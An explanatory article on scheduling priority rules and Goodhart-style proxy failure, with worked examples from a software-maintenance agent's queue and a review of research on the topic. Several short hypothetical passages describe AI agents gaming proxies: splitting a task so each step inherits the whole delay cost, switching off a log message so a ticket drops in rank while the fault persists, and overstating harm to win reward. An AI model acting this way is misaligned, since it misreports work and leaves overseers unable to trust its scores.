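# Proxy failures in agent scheduling: how priority rules come to favour the wrong work

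## What is a priority rule, and what does it stand in for?

A priority rule determines what a system does next when more work is waiting than it can do at once. Factories, hospitals and operating systems use such rules, and so do AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out work over many steps with little supervision. The rule ranks jobs by something the system can read off or estimate, such as how long a job has been waiting or what label somebody has given it. The designer usually cares about how much it is worth to do a job now rather than later, which is harder to measure. When the two would put jobs in a different order, the system keeps working at full speed but does the wrong jobs first.

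Suppose a company has an agent maintain a software product. Overnight, eleven bug reports come in, an automatic test starts to fail, a customer asks for a new export format, and a security researcher reports a hole in the login page. Each of these is a *task*, a unit of work that a system can start, pause and finish. The waiting tasks form the *queue*, or backlog. The *scheduler* is the part of the system that decides which waiting task comes next, and it may be only ten lines of code. Larger systems often also have an *orchestrator*, a program (frequently a language model) that divides work among several agents and tracks its progress, so it does much of the scheduling. The scheduler orders the queue by its *priority rule*, which gives each task a number called its *priority score*.

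The *goal* is what the designer wants all the work to achieve, perhaps that customers lose as little time and data as possible. No field in a bug report measures this, so the designer picks a *proxy*, a measurable quantity to use in place of the goal, such as a severity label or the number of complaints. Dividing the work adds more proxies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes an agent that sets out to save the world and spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it starts a sub-agent that pursues only money, the two agents have different goals, and the sub-agent's plans may be ruinous for the original agent. An orchestrator creates the same situation on a small scale when it gives one agent the job of making a failing test pass.

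### The rules in common use

First come, first served ranks tasks by time of arrival. It needs no estimates, and on a single machine it keeps the longest time between any task's arrival and completion as short as possible. Its weakness is that one eight-hour task at the front can hold up twenty tasks of five minutes each.

Under shortest job first, the scheduler picks the waiting task with the shortest running time. If all the tasks are present at the start, this minimizes the average completion time, because a short task at the front delays the others very little. But the scheduler needs each task's running time before the task runs, so operating systems estimate it, for example from a weighted average of earlier runs. If short tasks keep arriving, long tasks may also suffer *starvation*, which means waiting indefinitely because other tasks always rank above them.

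Many systems use fixed classes instead. The designer sets up a few levels, such as security, customer requests and housekeeping, and the scheduler turns to a lower level only when the levels above it are empty. Starvation then depends on the *load*, which is the rate at which work arrives as a share of the rate at which the system can complete it. If security tasks and customer requests alone arrive as fast as the agent can finish them, it never gets to the housekeeping.

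The usual remedy is *ageing*, which raises a task's score as it waits so that it eventually outranks any newcomer. With one extra point an hour, a housekeeping task that starts at 0 ties with a new 10-point task after ten hours. A variant called highest response ratio next adds ageing to shortest job first by scoring each task as (waiting time + running time) / running time. Every task starts at 1. A one-hour task reaches 2 after an hour in the queue and a five-hour task takes five hours, so short tasks still have the advantage but long ones catch up.

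A separate decision is whether to allow *preemption*, in which a higher-ranked task interrupts one that is already running. Without it, the report of a security hole in the login page has to wait until the agent finishes reformatting the manual. If preemption is allowed, the agent sets the manual aside to handle the report, but it must save its unfinished work and later find its place again.

Arrival time, length, class and waiting time are easy to record, which is a large part of their appeal. None of them is the same as the value of the work, but in one well-understood case a simple score produces exactly the order that the goal requires.

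### When a rule serves its goal exactly

Suppose one machine has a set of tasks to do, one at a time, and all of them are available at the start. Each task has a length and a *delay cost*, the loss for each hour it stays unfinished. The total loss is lowest when the machine does the tasks in order of delay cost divided by length, highest first. Operations researchers call this Smith's rule, after a 1956 result.

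The proof is an exchange argument, which swaps two neighbouring tasks, X and Y, in any schedule and compares the losses. Each hour of delay loses *c* for task X and *d* for task Y, and the tasks take *p* and *q* hours respectively. Swapping them doesn't affect any other task, because the pair fills the same stretch of time either way. Putting X first delays Y by *p* hours, a loss of *d* × *p*. Putting Y first delays X by *q* hours, a loss of *c* × *q*. So X should go first when *c* × *q* is larger than *d* × *p*, which is the same as *c*/*p* being larger than *d*/*q*.

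If tasks are not ordered from highest ratio to lowest, at least one pair of neighbours has the lower ratio first. Swapping that pair makes the total smaller. Repeating this until no such pair remains puts the tasks in order from highest ratio to lowest. Since any other order can be turned into this one without raising the total, no order has a smaller total.

Suppose task A costs 40 for each hour it is delayed and takes 5 hours to run. B costs 3 an hour to delay and C costs 1, and each takes 1 hour to run. Dividing delay cost by running time gives 8, 3 and 1, so Smith's rule runs A first, then B, then C.

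| Order | Hours at which the tasks finish | Total delay cost | Average finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Smith's rule) | 5, 6, 7 | 200 + 18 + 7 = 225 | 6.0 hours |
| B, A, C | 1, 6, 7 | 3 + 240 + 7 = 250 | 4.7 hours |
| B, C, A (shortest job first) | 1, 2, 7 | 3 + 2 + 280 = 285 | 3.3 hours |

Shortest job first does the two small tasks first and leaves A, the expensive one, for last, which raises the total from 225 to 285 (about 27 percent). The exchange argument shows how to bring it back to 225. Moving A ahead of C saves 40 and adds 5, and moving it ahead of B as well saves another 40 and adds 15. However, shortest job first looks much better on average finishing time, shown in the last column, and after two hours it has finished two tasks while Smith's rule has finished none.

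Shortest job first is still exact when every task has the same delay cost per hour, because the ratio then depends only on length and the two rules give the same order. Ranking by delay cost alone, highest first, gives the right order here but can also fail. If A took 20 hours instead of 5, its ratio would fall to 2 and B should go before A. The total would then be 865, compared with 885 when ranking by delay cost.

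In queueing theory, the counterpart for work that keeps arriving at random is the c-mu rule. The *c* is the delay cost of a class of tasks, and *μ* (mu) is the rate at which the machine finishes them, which is one divided by their average length. The product is again cost divided by length, but with the average length instead of the exact one. If losses grow steadily with time and the machine finishes each task before starting another, serving the class with the highest product first minimises the long-run delay cost.

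### What the exact case takes for granted

Smith's ratio is proven to serve the goal only under certain assumptions, including some about how tasks lose value, depend on each other and arrive. A task with a hard deadline may keep its full value until the deadline and lose all of it afterwards. Finding the order that minimises the total weight of late tasks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is both certain to find the best order and fast on long lists. If tasks depend on each other in simple chains, an extension of Smith's rule still gives the best order, but with arbitrary dependencies the problem is again NP-hard. If an important task is about to arrive, the best plan can be to leave the machine idle until it does, but a rule that only ranks the waiting tasks cannot produce that plan.

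Designers can often accept approximations on these points, but the inputs are a more serious problem. A delay cost is a claim about what the finished work will be worth, and for much of what agents do, nobody can know that beforehand. A complaint that seems to describe a cosmetic fault may turn out to come from a data leak, and an experiment is worth running because its result is unknown. A factory can take *c* from a contract that sets a penalty for each day of delay, but the agent with eleven bug reports has no such figure to use.

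Length is also a guess. A scheduler can average the past runs of a nightly program, but a request to find out why the server is slow has no past runs, and an agent may take four minutes or all night to finish it. Smith's rule tolerates some of this uncertainty. If lengths are random but independent of each other, ranking jobs by delay cost over *expected* length still gives the lowest expected total delay cost, provided the expectations are right.

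Smith's rule gives the optimal order for the numbers in the queue, but those numbers depend on labels that can be wrong. In most organisations the person who files a task picks its severity from a short menu, and in some a language model now reads the request and assigns the priority. A single wrong label can remove the rule's advantage. If somebody marks task A as costing 4 an hour when the true figure is 40, its ratio becomes 0.8, Smith's rule puts it last, and the real loss is 285, the same as under shortest job first.

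In practice, the scheduler uses a label to stand in for how much harm a delay would do, and an estimate to stand in for how long the task will take. Past records may show that these track the real quantities quite well, but they may not continue to once the scheduler acts on them. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s over control of the money supply.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the later proverb

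In the late 1960s, monetarist economists argued that governments should watch the quantity of money. This was useful only if the "demand for money" was predictable, meaning that the amount of money people held had a steady relation to incomes and interest rates. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank had him test this on British data. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relation looked quite stable for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure. It also used his results as one argument for giving up direct limits on bank lending, since changing interest rates would give it enough control if the relation was stable.

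The Bank introduced its new regime in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation for £M3 broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it. His explanation is that the new regime encouraged banks to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some well-placed customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and redepositing the money. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. Whatever the cause, the relation for M1 held through the same period. Goodhart also noticed that in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

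Goodhart turned this into a remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the wording as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the stronger version in Goodhart's memoir, the regularity will collapse whenever a government relies on it. Goodhart calls the remark a "jocular footnote", and the evidence behind it came from a few turbulent years in which much else was going wrong.

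Steele points out that the regularity the law refers to can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data was collected. The same applies to queues. A team may find that last year's tasks labelled "urgent" really were the costly ones. But if the label had no effect on the order of work last year, people had no particular reason to use it carelessly or strategically. Once the scheduler ranks tasks by the label, they have a reason to, and last year's figures describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

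The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a related idea by studying government programmes. He set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). An earlier version of the paper dates from a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote Campbell's law in full and note that it arguably came before Goodhart's. According to the law, the more weight a social statistic carries in decisions, the more people are tempted to tamper with it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover this damage to the activity. In scheduling, a label can mislead the scheduler once it loses its meaning, and it can also harm the work itself if the people who file tasks start to spend their time on getting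 the label.

Most people know the idea in yet another form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording goes back to Hoskin (1996), not to Goodhart, who is often credited with it. *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, Hoskin's essay on the history of accountability, gives Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern lists that essay among her references in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a critique of the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, places the better-known sentence on page 308 of her article. She was writing about examinations, where the more everyone expects a student to get a good degree, the less anyone can learn about the student from it.

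The proverb is easier to remember than Goodhart's 1975 sentence, but it is cruder because it makes failure sound automatic and total. Manheim and Garrabrant say more carefully that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relation between goal and proxy collapse. They divide these effects into four kinds and say their importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. *Proxy failure* here means any loss of agreement between proxy and goal that comes from selecting or acting on the proxy.

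In their basic model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal admits only options whose proxy value reaches a threshold. A queue under heavy load works similarly, except that the system's capacity sets the threshold. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the system favours options that score high on the proxy, and it can change a great deal even when the rule stays the same. An agent that finishes twelve tasks a day and has thirteen waiting will do nearly all of them today, whatever their scores. With twelve hundred waiting, it will do only the top one percent, and if new work keeps arriving at that rate, the score determines which tasks ever get done.

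## In what ways can a priority score come apart from the worth of the work?

When there is time for only twelve of twelve hundred waiting tasks, a score has to be right about the tasks it ranks highest, which is where it tends to be least reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the reasons into four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in the queue of an agent that maintains a software product. Suppose its scheduler estimates each task's delay cost, mostly from the number of complaints, and runs the task with the highest estimate first. Each task takes about an hour unless another length is given.

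### Regressional failure

The simplest model is *M* = *G* + noise, where the proxy *M* is a task's priority score, the goal *G* is the actual loss from an hour's delay, and the noise is random error. A task with a very high score probably has a fairly high *G*, but its score probably also includes a large error in its favour. Suppose an hour's delay causes a loss of 5 for each of ten bug reports, and the estimates are off by up to 3 in either direction. The report at the top of the queue may score nearly 8, although its actual loss is still 5. The errors may well average out over all ten reports, but the report with the highest score is one that was overestimated.

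Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure. It is also fairly mild in their model, since tasks with high scores are still better on average than the rest. The loss depends on the size of the errors relative to the real differences between tasks.

### Extremal failure

Extremal failure occurs when scores are so high that the designer has little or no record of how they compare with the true delay cost. One cause is a formula that is too simple. Suppose past tickets had at most ten complaints each, and every complaint seemed to add about 2 an hour to the delay cost, so the designer sets the score at 2*n* for *n* complaints. The true delay cost is 2*n* − 0.02*n*², because later complaints increasingly come from the same customers. At five complaints, the score is 10 and the true cost is 9.5, a difference too small to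 notice. At fifty complaints, the score is 100 but the true cost is only 50, so the scheduler puts this ticket ahead of a security hole whose true cost is 90 an hour.

The other cause is a change of regime, where the relation between score and worth changes once the score passes some boundary. In the simple model, the worth *G* equals *M* + *x* up to some value of the score *M*, and *M* + *y* beyond it. For example, a ticket that draws more than sixty complaints in an hour might nearly always come from an outage at the company that hosts the servers, which the agent can't fix. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. A severity menu that stops at "critical" has the same defect, since a slow login page and a leak of every password can both get the top mark.

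More data from ordinary weeks may reveal that a curve bends. It can't reveal a boundary that no ticket has crossed yet.

### Causal failure

Causal failure occurs when the system or its designer changes something, rather than only choosing among tasks, and the change breaks the link between score and worth. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a model of wind speeds used to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind there, and the model will no longer hold, even if it was entirely correct before they were built. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal failure according to what the intervention changes.

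The crudest way is metric manipulation, which changes only the score. An orchestrator can do this by splitting a task. Suppose it has to move a database, which takes eight hours and has a delay cost of 16 an hour. Smith's rule divides delay cost by length, so the move scores 2. A one-hour repair with a delay cost of 6 an hour scores 6 and goes first. If the orchestrator splits the move into eight one-hour steps and assigns the full delay cost of 16 to each, every step scores 16 and goes ahead of the repair. But customers gain nothing from the move until the last step is finished, so the repair should still go first. The total delay cost is 150 if the repair goes first and 182 if the move does.

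Splitting a task is harmless unless each piece is given the delay cost of the whole. If the eight hours consisted of eight separate fixes with a delay cost of 2 each, every piece would score 2, the same as the whole. When all the value comes at the end, the scheduler has to keep scoring the steps as one task.

A priority score can also stop reflecting the worth of the work when a ticket's age is reset. Suppose an ageing rule adds a point a day, housekeeping tasks start at 0 and ordinary work scores 40. Somebody then adds a script that closes any ticket after thirty days without activity, and anyone who still has the problem reopens the ticket, which resets its age to zero. Inactive housekeeping tickets now never get above 30 points, so the ageing rule no longer prevents starvation, even though the average age of open tickets has fallen.

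A scheduler can distort a score by making tasks wait. A trivial fault that draws one complaint a day has thirty after a month in the queue, while a serious fault that draws six an hour has only six after its first hour. If the score is the total number of complaints, the trivial fault goes first, because waiting has raised its score without making it more important to fix.

In the second kind of causal failure, someone intervenes on an intermediary, a link in the causal chain from the goal to the score. Suppose harmful faults cause errors, the software logs the errors, and the scheduler counts the log entries. If the designer saves disk space by capping the log at a hundred entries an hour for each component, every fault that reaches the cap scores a hundred, however much harm it does. In the simple model, the regulator sets the link to a fixed value, which makes the goal and the score independent.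 This is easy to miss because customers are no worse off on the day of the change. An agent told to reduce the number of high-scoring tickets could get a similar result by switching off the log message. The ticket would drop down the queue while the fault continued.

The third kind acts on a shared cause of both the score and the worth. For example, a scheduler might rank bug reports by how complete they are, because complete reports have mostly come from experienced testers, who also know which faults matter. If the company then trains all its testers to the same high standard, the reports become more complete and the faults in them more important. But the remaining differences in completeness are now mostly due to chance, so a ranking based on them is mostly random. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Pupils do better on two different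 tests, but the results of the two tests are likely to agree less than before. The outcome needn't be worse overall, though further selection on the same measure can be counterproductive.

Selection alone can produce a similar result. If the load rises until only reports from experienced testers get through, completeness will be a poor guide to worth within that group, even though nobody has changed the testers or the reports. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to extremal failure. They make a similar point about causes the designer has overlooked. If the number of complaints also depends on how talkative a customer is, this may just add noise and make regressional failure worse, or it may change the shape of the relation between complaints and worth and cause extremal failure. It becomes a causal failure only when somebody intervenes, in which case there is a particular change to look for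 and perhaps reverse.

### Adversarial failure

People other than the designer often have an interest in the queue. In one form of adversarial failure, one of them knows how the score works and chooses what to submit accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant write the designer's measure as the goal plus an error, *M* = *G* + *X*. The other party has its own goal, *H*, and selects for *H* × *X*. Suppose a sales team has a hundred requests it could file, and the scheduler gives extra points to anything that involves the login page. The team files the requests that would help it sell and also involve the login page, and everything in those requests may be true.

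If *X* averages zero, then across all hundred requests *H* × *X* is uncorrelated with what the team wants. But the scheduler mostly serves tasks with positive *X*, and among those *H* × *X* rises with what the team wants, so the scheduler's selection favours the team's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant name this case after Campbell's law.

In the other form, called the cobra effect, the designer gives the other party a motive to game the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. In the model, an incentive adds the designer's measure to the other party's existing goals. A bonus for each high-priority ticket closed gives a programmer a reason to open more of them, and an AI agent that earns reward in the same way has a similar incentive.

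### A case that fits two variants

Suppose a coding agent, rather than the orchestrator, splits the database move into eight steps, and the orchestrator gives more work to agents that finish more tasks. This could count as either metric manipulation or adversarial failure. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher changing pupils' grades as causal failure only if the teacher is also the regulator, the one who uses the grades to pursue a goal. They also describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal failure. Adversarial failure is therefore really one of the other three mechanisms, brought about by someone with different aims.

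It is debatable whether a language model agent has aims of its own. The first repair, scoring the database move as a single task, restores the right order either way, though what happens afterwards depends on the answer. A faulty clean-up script will stay fixed once corrected, but an agent that gains from high scores may find another way to raise them, for instance by overstating the harm a delay would cause. The designer needs to know both how the score went up and whether anyone gains from raising it, and the four labels don't separate these two questions.

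The distinction between regressional and extremal failure is more directly useful. A second, independent estimate will often expose a random error, but not an error in the formula if both estimates use it.

### Missing features and wrong weights

Failures also differ in what is wrong with the proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth distinguishes proxies that omit some features of the goal from proxies that include the right features but combine them too simply, for example by weighting them all equally. A proxy may also measure something else that only correlates with the goal, such as the number of complaints.

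The three tasks from the earlier table, with delay costs of 40, 3 and 1 an hour, show the difference between omitting delay cost and scoring it on the wrong scale. Shortest job first omits delay cost, which raised the loss from 225 to 285. A menu that gives 3 points for critical, 2 for normal and 1 for minor includes delay cost and ranks the three tasks correctly by harm. But the critical task takes five hours and the others one each, so dividing points by length gives 0.6, 2 and 1. The critical task still goes last and the loss is still 285, because the menu has reduced a ratio of 40 to 1 to one of 3 to 1. Changing the points to 40, 3 and 1 would fix this, but no choice of points can help a scheduler that has no field for delay cost.

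Neth restates a general result about missing features from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who modelled what happens when people give an AI system an incomplete version of what they want. The state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value, and more of any feature uses up limited resources. The goal depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them and rises with each one it includes. When the system has raised the proxy as far as it can, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value.

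The proof is an exchange argument, like the one for Smith's rule. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum, but a feature it omits is still above its minimum. The system could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

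Neth illustrates this with an example in which the goal is to maximise the sum of two features, *x* and *y*, under the limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Neither feature can go below 0. In software, *x* could stand for new functions and *y* for security. The sum is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are at about 3.32. A system that maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. The resulting total of 4.25 is a fall from 6 if both features started at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both started at 2.

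Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under a technical condition, maximising the proxy can push true value below any given level, but only if the features the proxy omits can fall far enough. Neth objects that they often can't, and that the condition excludes every goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions. The first is that the best achievable state contains at least some of an omitted feature. Maximising the proxy will then miss that state, though it may still improve on the present. The second, stronger condition is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing. The stronger condition seems plausible for software, since a product with no security is probably worse than the current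 one, whatever else it can do. But these results only describe where the process ends, not how soon the harm begins.

Wrong weights do much less damage in the same example. If the proxy counts *x* double, the system stops at about 3.74 for *x* and 2.74 for *y*, a total of 6.47, which is close to the best. It stops there because each further gain in *x* uses more resources than the last. A queue under heavy load may have no such limit. If every request for a new function scores one point more than any security task, and they never run out, the scheduler never reaches the security tasks, just as if the score had left security out.

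### One mechanism or several?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that all these cases come from a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. There is pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal.

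In 1902, French officials in Hanoi campaigned against rats by paying for dead ones and later, as the corpses piled up, for tails alone. People could earn the reward by killing rats, which served the officials' goal, but they also cut the tails off live rats and bred rats for their tails. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless animals and the rat population surged.

Proxy failure doesn't require intent. "Agents" in their sense include peacocks competing for mates and even patterns in the brain competing for attention. Random variation will sooner or later produce an easy way to raise the proxy, and selection will then favour it. This pressure doesn't always lead to failure, because some proxies are tied so closely to the goal that they can't be faked, and some regulators face pressure themselves. For example, a firm that rewards the wrong numbers for too long may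 go bankrupt.

John and colleagues also explain why regulators can rarely do without a proxy. Regulators usually can't observe the goal directly or predict all the consequences of an action. To choose consistently between any two options, they also need to rank the options on a single scale, such as a priority score. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* adds that regulators may have to decide before the relevant information is available. For example, the editors of a scientific journal would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information comes too late.

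In one of the twenty commentaries published with the paper, Kapeller and colleagues objected that proxies can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone pursuing them. John and colleagues agreed in their reply and distinguished two kinds of failure. In *closed* proxy failure, optimising the proxy makes it worse, so relying on it more tends to add to the damage. In *open* proxy failure, the proxy is poor for outside reasons, and relying on it more may even help. Regressional failure doesn't fit neatly into either category. The errors in the scores stay the same size, so the measure hasn't deteriorated, but choosing the top-scoring tasks still favours those whose worth was overestimated.

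Two other commentators asked whose goal should count. Nonacs argued that a peahen's real goal includes having attractive sons, so choosing a mate by his tail isn't a failure. Pernu pointed out that addiction is a success by the standard of the brain's dopamine system, and suggested judging by the goal of the larger system instead. John and colleagues answered that there is no single correct goal, and that the larger system's goal doesn't always take precedence. For example, a company may meet its profit target by getting its customers addicted, but the customers' goals arguably matter more.

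This answers the objections, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since John and colleagues accept that one can always find some goal by which a system has not failed. Calling something a proxy failure therefore means little until somebody has named the goal. The designer of a software queue can at least write the goal down. John and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet rigorously tested the claim that proxy and goal are less likely to coincide in more complex systems.

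### Scheduling bugs and badly chosen goals

Important tasks can also wait too long even when the scores are accurate, for example because a bug stops the program from following its own rule. If the program stores scores as text and sorts them in reverse alphabetical order, 9 comes before 85, so a spelling mistake scored 9 is fixed before a security hole scored 85. Somebody can find the bug by sorting the queue by hand and comparing the result with the order in which the agent did the work.

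A priority score can also differ from the worth of the work because the goal itself is wrong. If a company's stated goal is to receive as few complaints as possible, an agent that spends its days on minor requests from the customers who complain most may be serving that goal very well. A better proxy won't help if the queue would still look wrong when ranked by exactly how much each task contributes to the goal.

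*Building less-flawed metrics*, a 2023 paper on designing measures and incentives, lists confusion about the goal among four main causes of failure, and treats an incoherent goal as worse. For example, a company might want every fault fixed within a day and also want the agent always to work on the costliest fault first. It can have both when there are few faults, but once costly faults arrive fast enough to fill the agent's day, the less costly ones will miss the deadline, and no priority score can satisfy both demands.

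## How much is lost when priority scores are noisy estimates?

Regressional failure is the tendency of top-ranked tasks to be overestimated. The loss it causes depends on how large the errors are and how many tasks the system has to leave out. Suppose each task's score is its worth plus a random error, where both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1. Worth is the true delay cost, measured in standard deviations from the average, so an average task is worth 0 and about one task in six is worth more than 1. All tasks take equally long, and the system has time for a tenth of them.

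Suppose that each task in an invented queue has a score equal to its true worth plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a scheduler knew the true worth of every task and served the top tenth, those tasks would average 1.755 in worth. If it ranked tasks by score instead, the top tenth of scores would average 1.755 × √2, or about 2.48, because the scores have a variance of 2. Worth and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average half of a high score is error, and the tasks served would average only 1.24 in worth. The noise therefore reduces the average worth of the tasks served by 29 percent, although ranking by score is still far better than picking tasks at random, which would average 0.

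### The optimizer's curse

In this example, the scheduler loses 0.51 of worth per task (1.755 minus 1.24) because it picks some of the wrong ones. The tasks it picks are also worth 1.24 less on average than their scores (2.48 minus 1.24). This overestimate is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

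*Optimizer's curse*, an online explainer, retells their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. The choice loses no value, since the options are equally good.

When the options differ in true value, the disappointment is smaller, but choosing the wrong one starts to matter. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The chance of picking the best option is 73 percent in the first case and 92 percent in the second, up from 33 percent when the options are equal. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave the disappointment at a separation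 of 1 as 0.22, less than half the corrected figure.

A closely related problem in statistics is called the winner's curse. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) explain that looking only at statistically significant results leads people to overestimate effects. The problem is worse when studies have little chance of detecting a real effect (low power). A queue's cut-off works like a significance threshold, and it also does the most harm when errors in the scores are large compared with the real differences between tasks.

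When every score is equally noisy, the designer can remove the disappointment by halving all the scores. This leaves the order unchanged, so the system does the same tasks and still loses 29 percent. Only better estimates reduce that loss. For example, averaging two independent estimates of each task would raise the mean worth from 1.24 to 1.43.

### Why the loss falls on particular kinds of work

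In most queues, some tasks are much easier to assess than others. The software agent may have exact records of how many customers a failing payment page affects, but only a rough guess at what a redesign of the database would be worth. Suppose true worth has the same distribution for both kinds of task, but the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the easier half of the queue and 2 for the harder half.

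If the scheduler knew every task's true value, it would serve a tenth of each half. Ranking by raw score, it serves about 17 percent of the badly measured tasks and 3 percent of the well-measured ones. Noise spreads the badly measured scores twice as far as the well-measured ones, so many more of them pass the cut-off of about 2.12. A well-measured task with that score is worth 1.70 on average and a badly measured one 0.42, but the scheduler gives them the same priority.

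The remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each score towards the average for its kind of task, and pulls less reliable scores further. A score's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in worth, which is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the well-measured half and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for the other half. Since both kinds average 0, the scheduler multiplies each score by its reliability and ranks tasks by the result.

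| How the scheduler picks the top tenth | Share from the well-measured half | Mean worth of those picks | Mean worth of the badly measured picks | Mean worth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 14% | 2.04 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Shrunk score | 86% | 1.33 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Well-measured tasks only | 100% | 1.25 | none picked | 1.25 |
| True worth | 50% | 1.755 | 1.755 | 1.755 |

The scheduler would do better to ignore the badly measured half of the queue than to rank every task by its raw score. Serving only the best fifth of the well-measured tasks gives 1.25, compared with 0.86 for the raw ranking. Shrinkage does slightly better still, because a badly measured task can still be served if its score is high enough. With shrinkage, the raw score needed is about 1.06 for a well-measured task and about 4.25 for a badly measured one.

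If the assumptions hold, no other ranking based on the same scores has a higher expected worth. But the scheduler now neglects work that is hard to assess instead of work that is easy to assess. It serves only 3 percent of the badly measured tasks, although a tenth of them deserve it. A valuable database redesign will therefore usually wait until somebody estimates its worth more carefully.

### What shrinkage needs to know

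To shrink a score correctly, the designer needs to know the average worth of that kind of task, how much true worth varies, and how large the errors are. The designer can find the reliability by having two people independently estimate the same tasks. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their estimates equals the reliability. Asking the same language model twice is less informative because it may repeat its mistakes, which would make its scores look more reliable than they are.

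Small mistakes in these inputs do limited damage. If the designer thinks true worth varies twice as much as it does, the multipliers become 0.94 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The tasks served then average 1.16, still much better than the 0.86 without correction. Mistaking which half is noisier is more serious. If the two multipliers are swapped, nearly every task served comes from the badly measured half, and the average falls to 0.63, lower than with no correction.

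Shrinking scores towards the wrong average can also put the wrong work first. Suppose database projects are worth 1 on average, and one of them scores 3. Its score should shrink to 1.4, but a scheduler that shrinks towards 0 gives it 0.6 and wrongly places it behind a routine repair whose score shrinks to 1.2. Shrinkage also doesn't remove a constant bias. If every security report scores one point too high, their average is one point too high as well, so the scheduler shrinks them towards an inflated figure.

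Multiplying by a fixed reliability also assumes that a score of 8 predicts twice as much worth as a score of 4. That is true when worth and error are both normally distributed. But if very large errors are fairly common, a score of 8 may predict less worth than a score of 4, because it is more likely to be a mistake.

### When a few errors are enormous

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. They use the same model of a score as goal plus error, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, and assume that the error *ξ* is independent of the goal. They then select the top fraction *α* of options by *M* and study how the correlation between *M* and *G* among those options changes as *α* shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if further selection becomes useless and *strong* if it becomes harmful. Which one occurs depends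 on how quickly extreme values of the goal and the error become rare, that is, on the tails of their distributions.

If goal and error are both normal, the correlation among the top options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. It is roughly 1/(*ε*√(2 ln(1/*α*))), where *ε* is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The correlation falls mainly because the remaining tasks have very similar scores. Their mean worth keeps rising as selection gets stricter. In the first example above, it is 1.24 for the top 10 percent and 1.88 for the top 1 percent.

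In the easiest case, the tasks' true worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error in their scores is exponential. Exponential errors are memoryless, which means that when an error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same whatever the threshold. Once the cut-off is above 1, a task needs a positive error to pass it, and how far it passes depends only on chance. Among the tasks that pass, the correlation between score and worth is then exactly zero. Raising the cut-off further no longer raises their mean worth, an effect called weak Goodhart. With an average error of 0.1, for example, the top tenth of tasks have an average worth of about 0.90, and so do the top thousandth.

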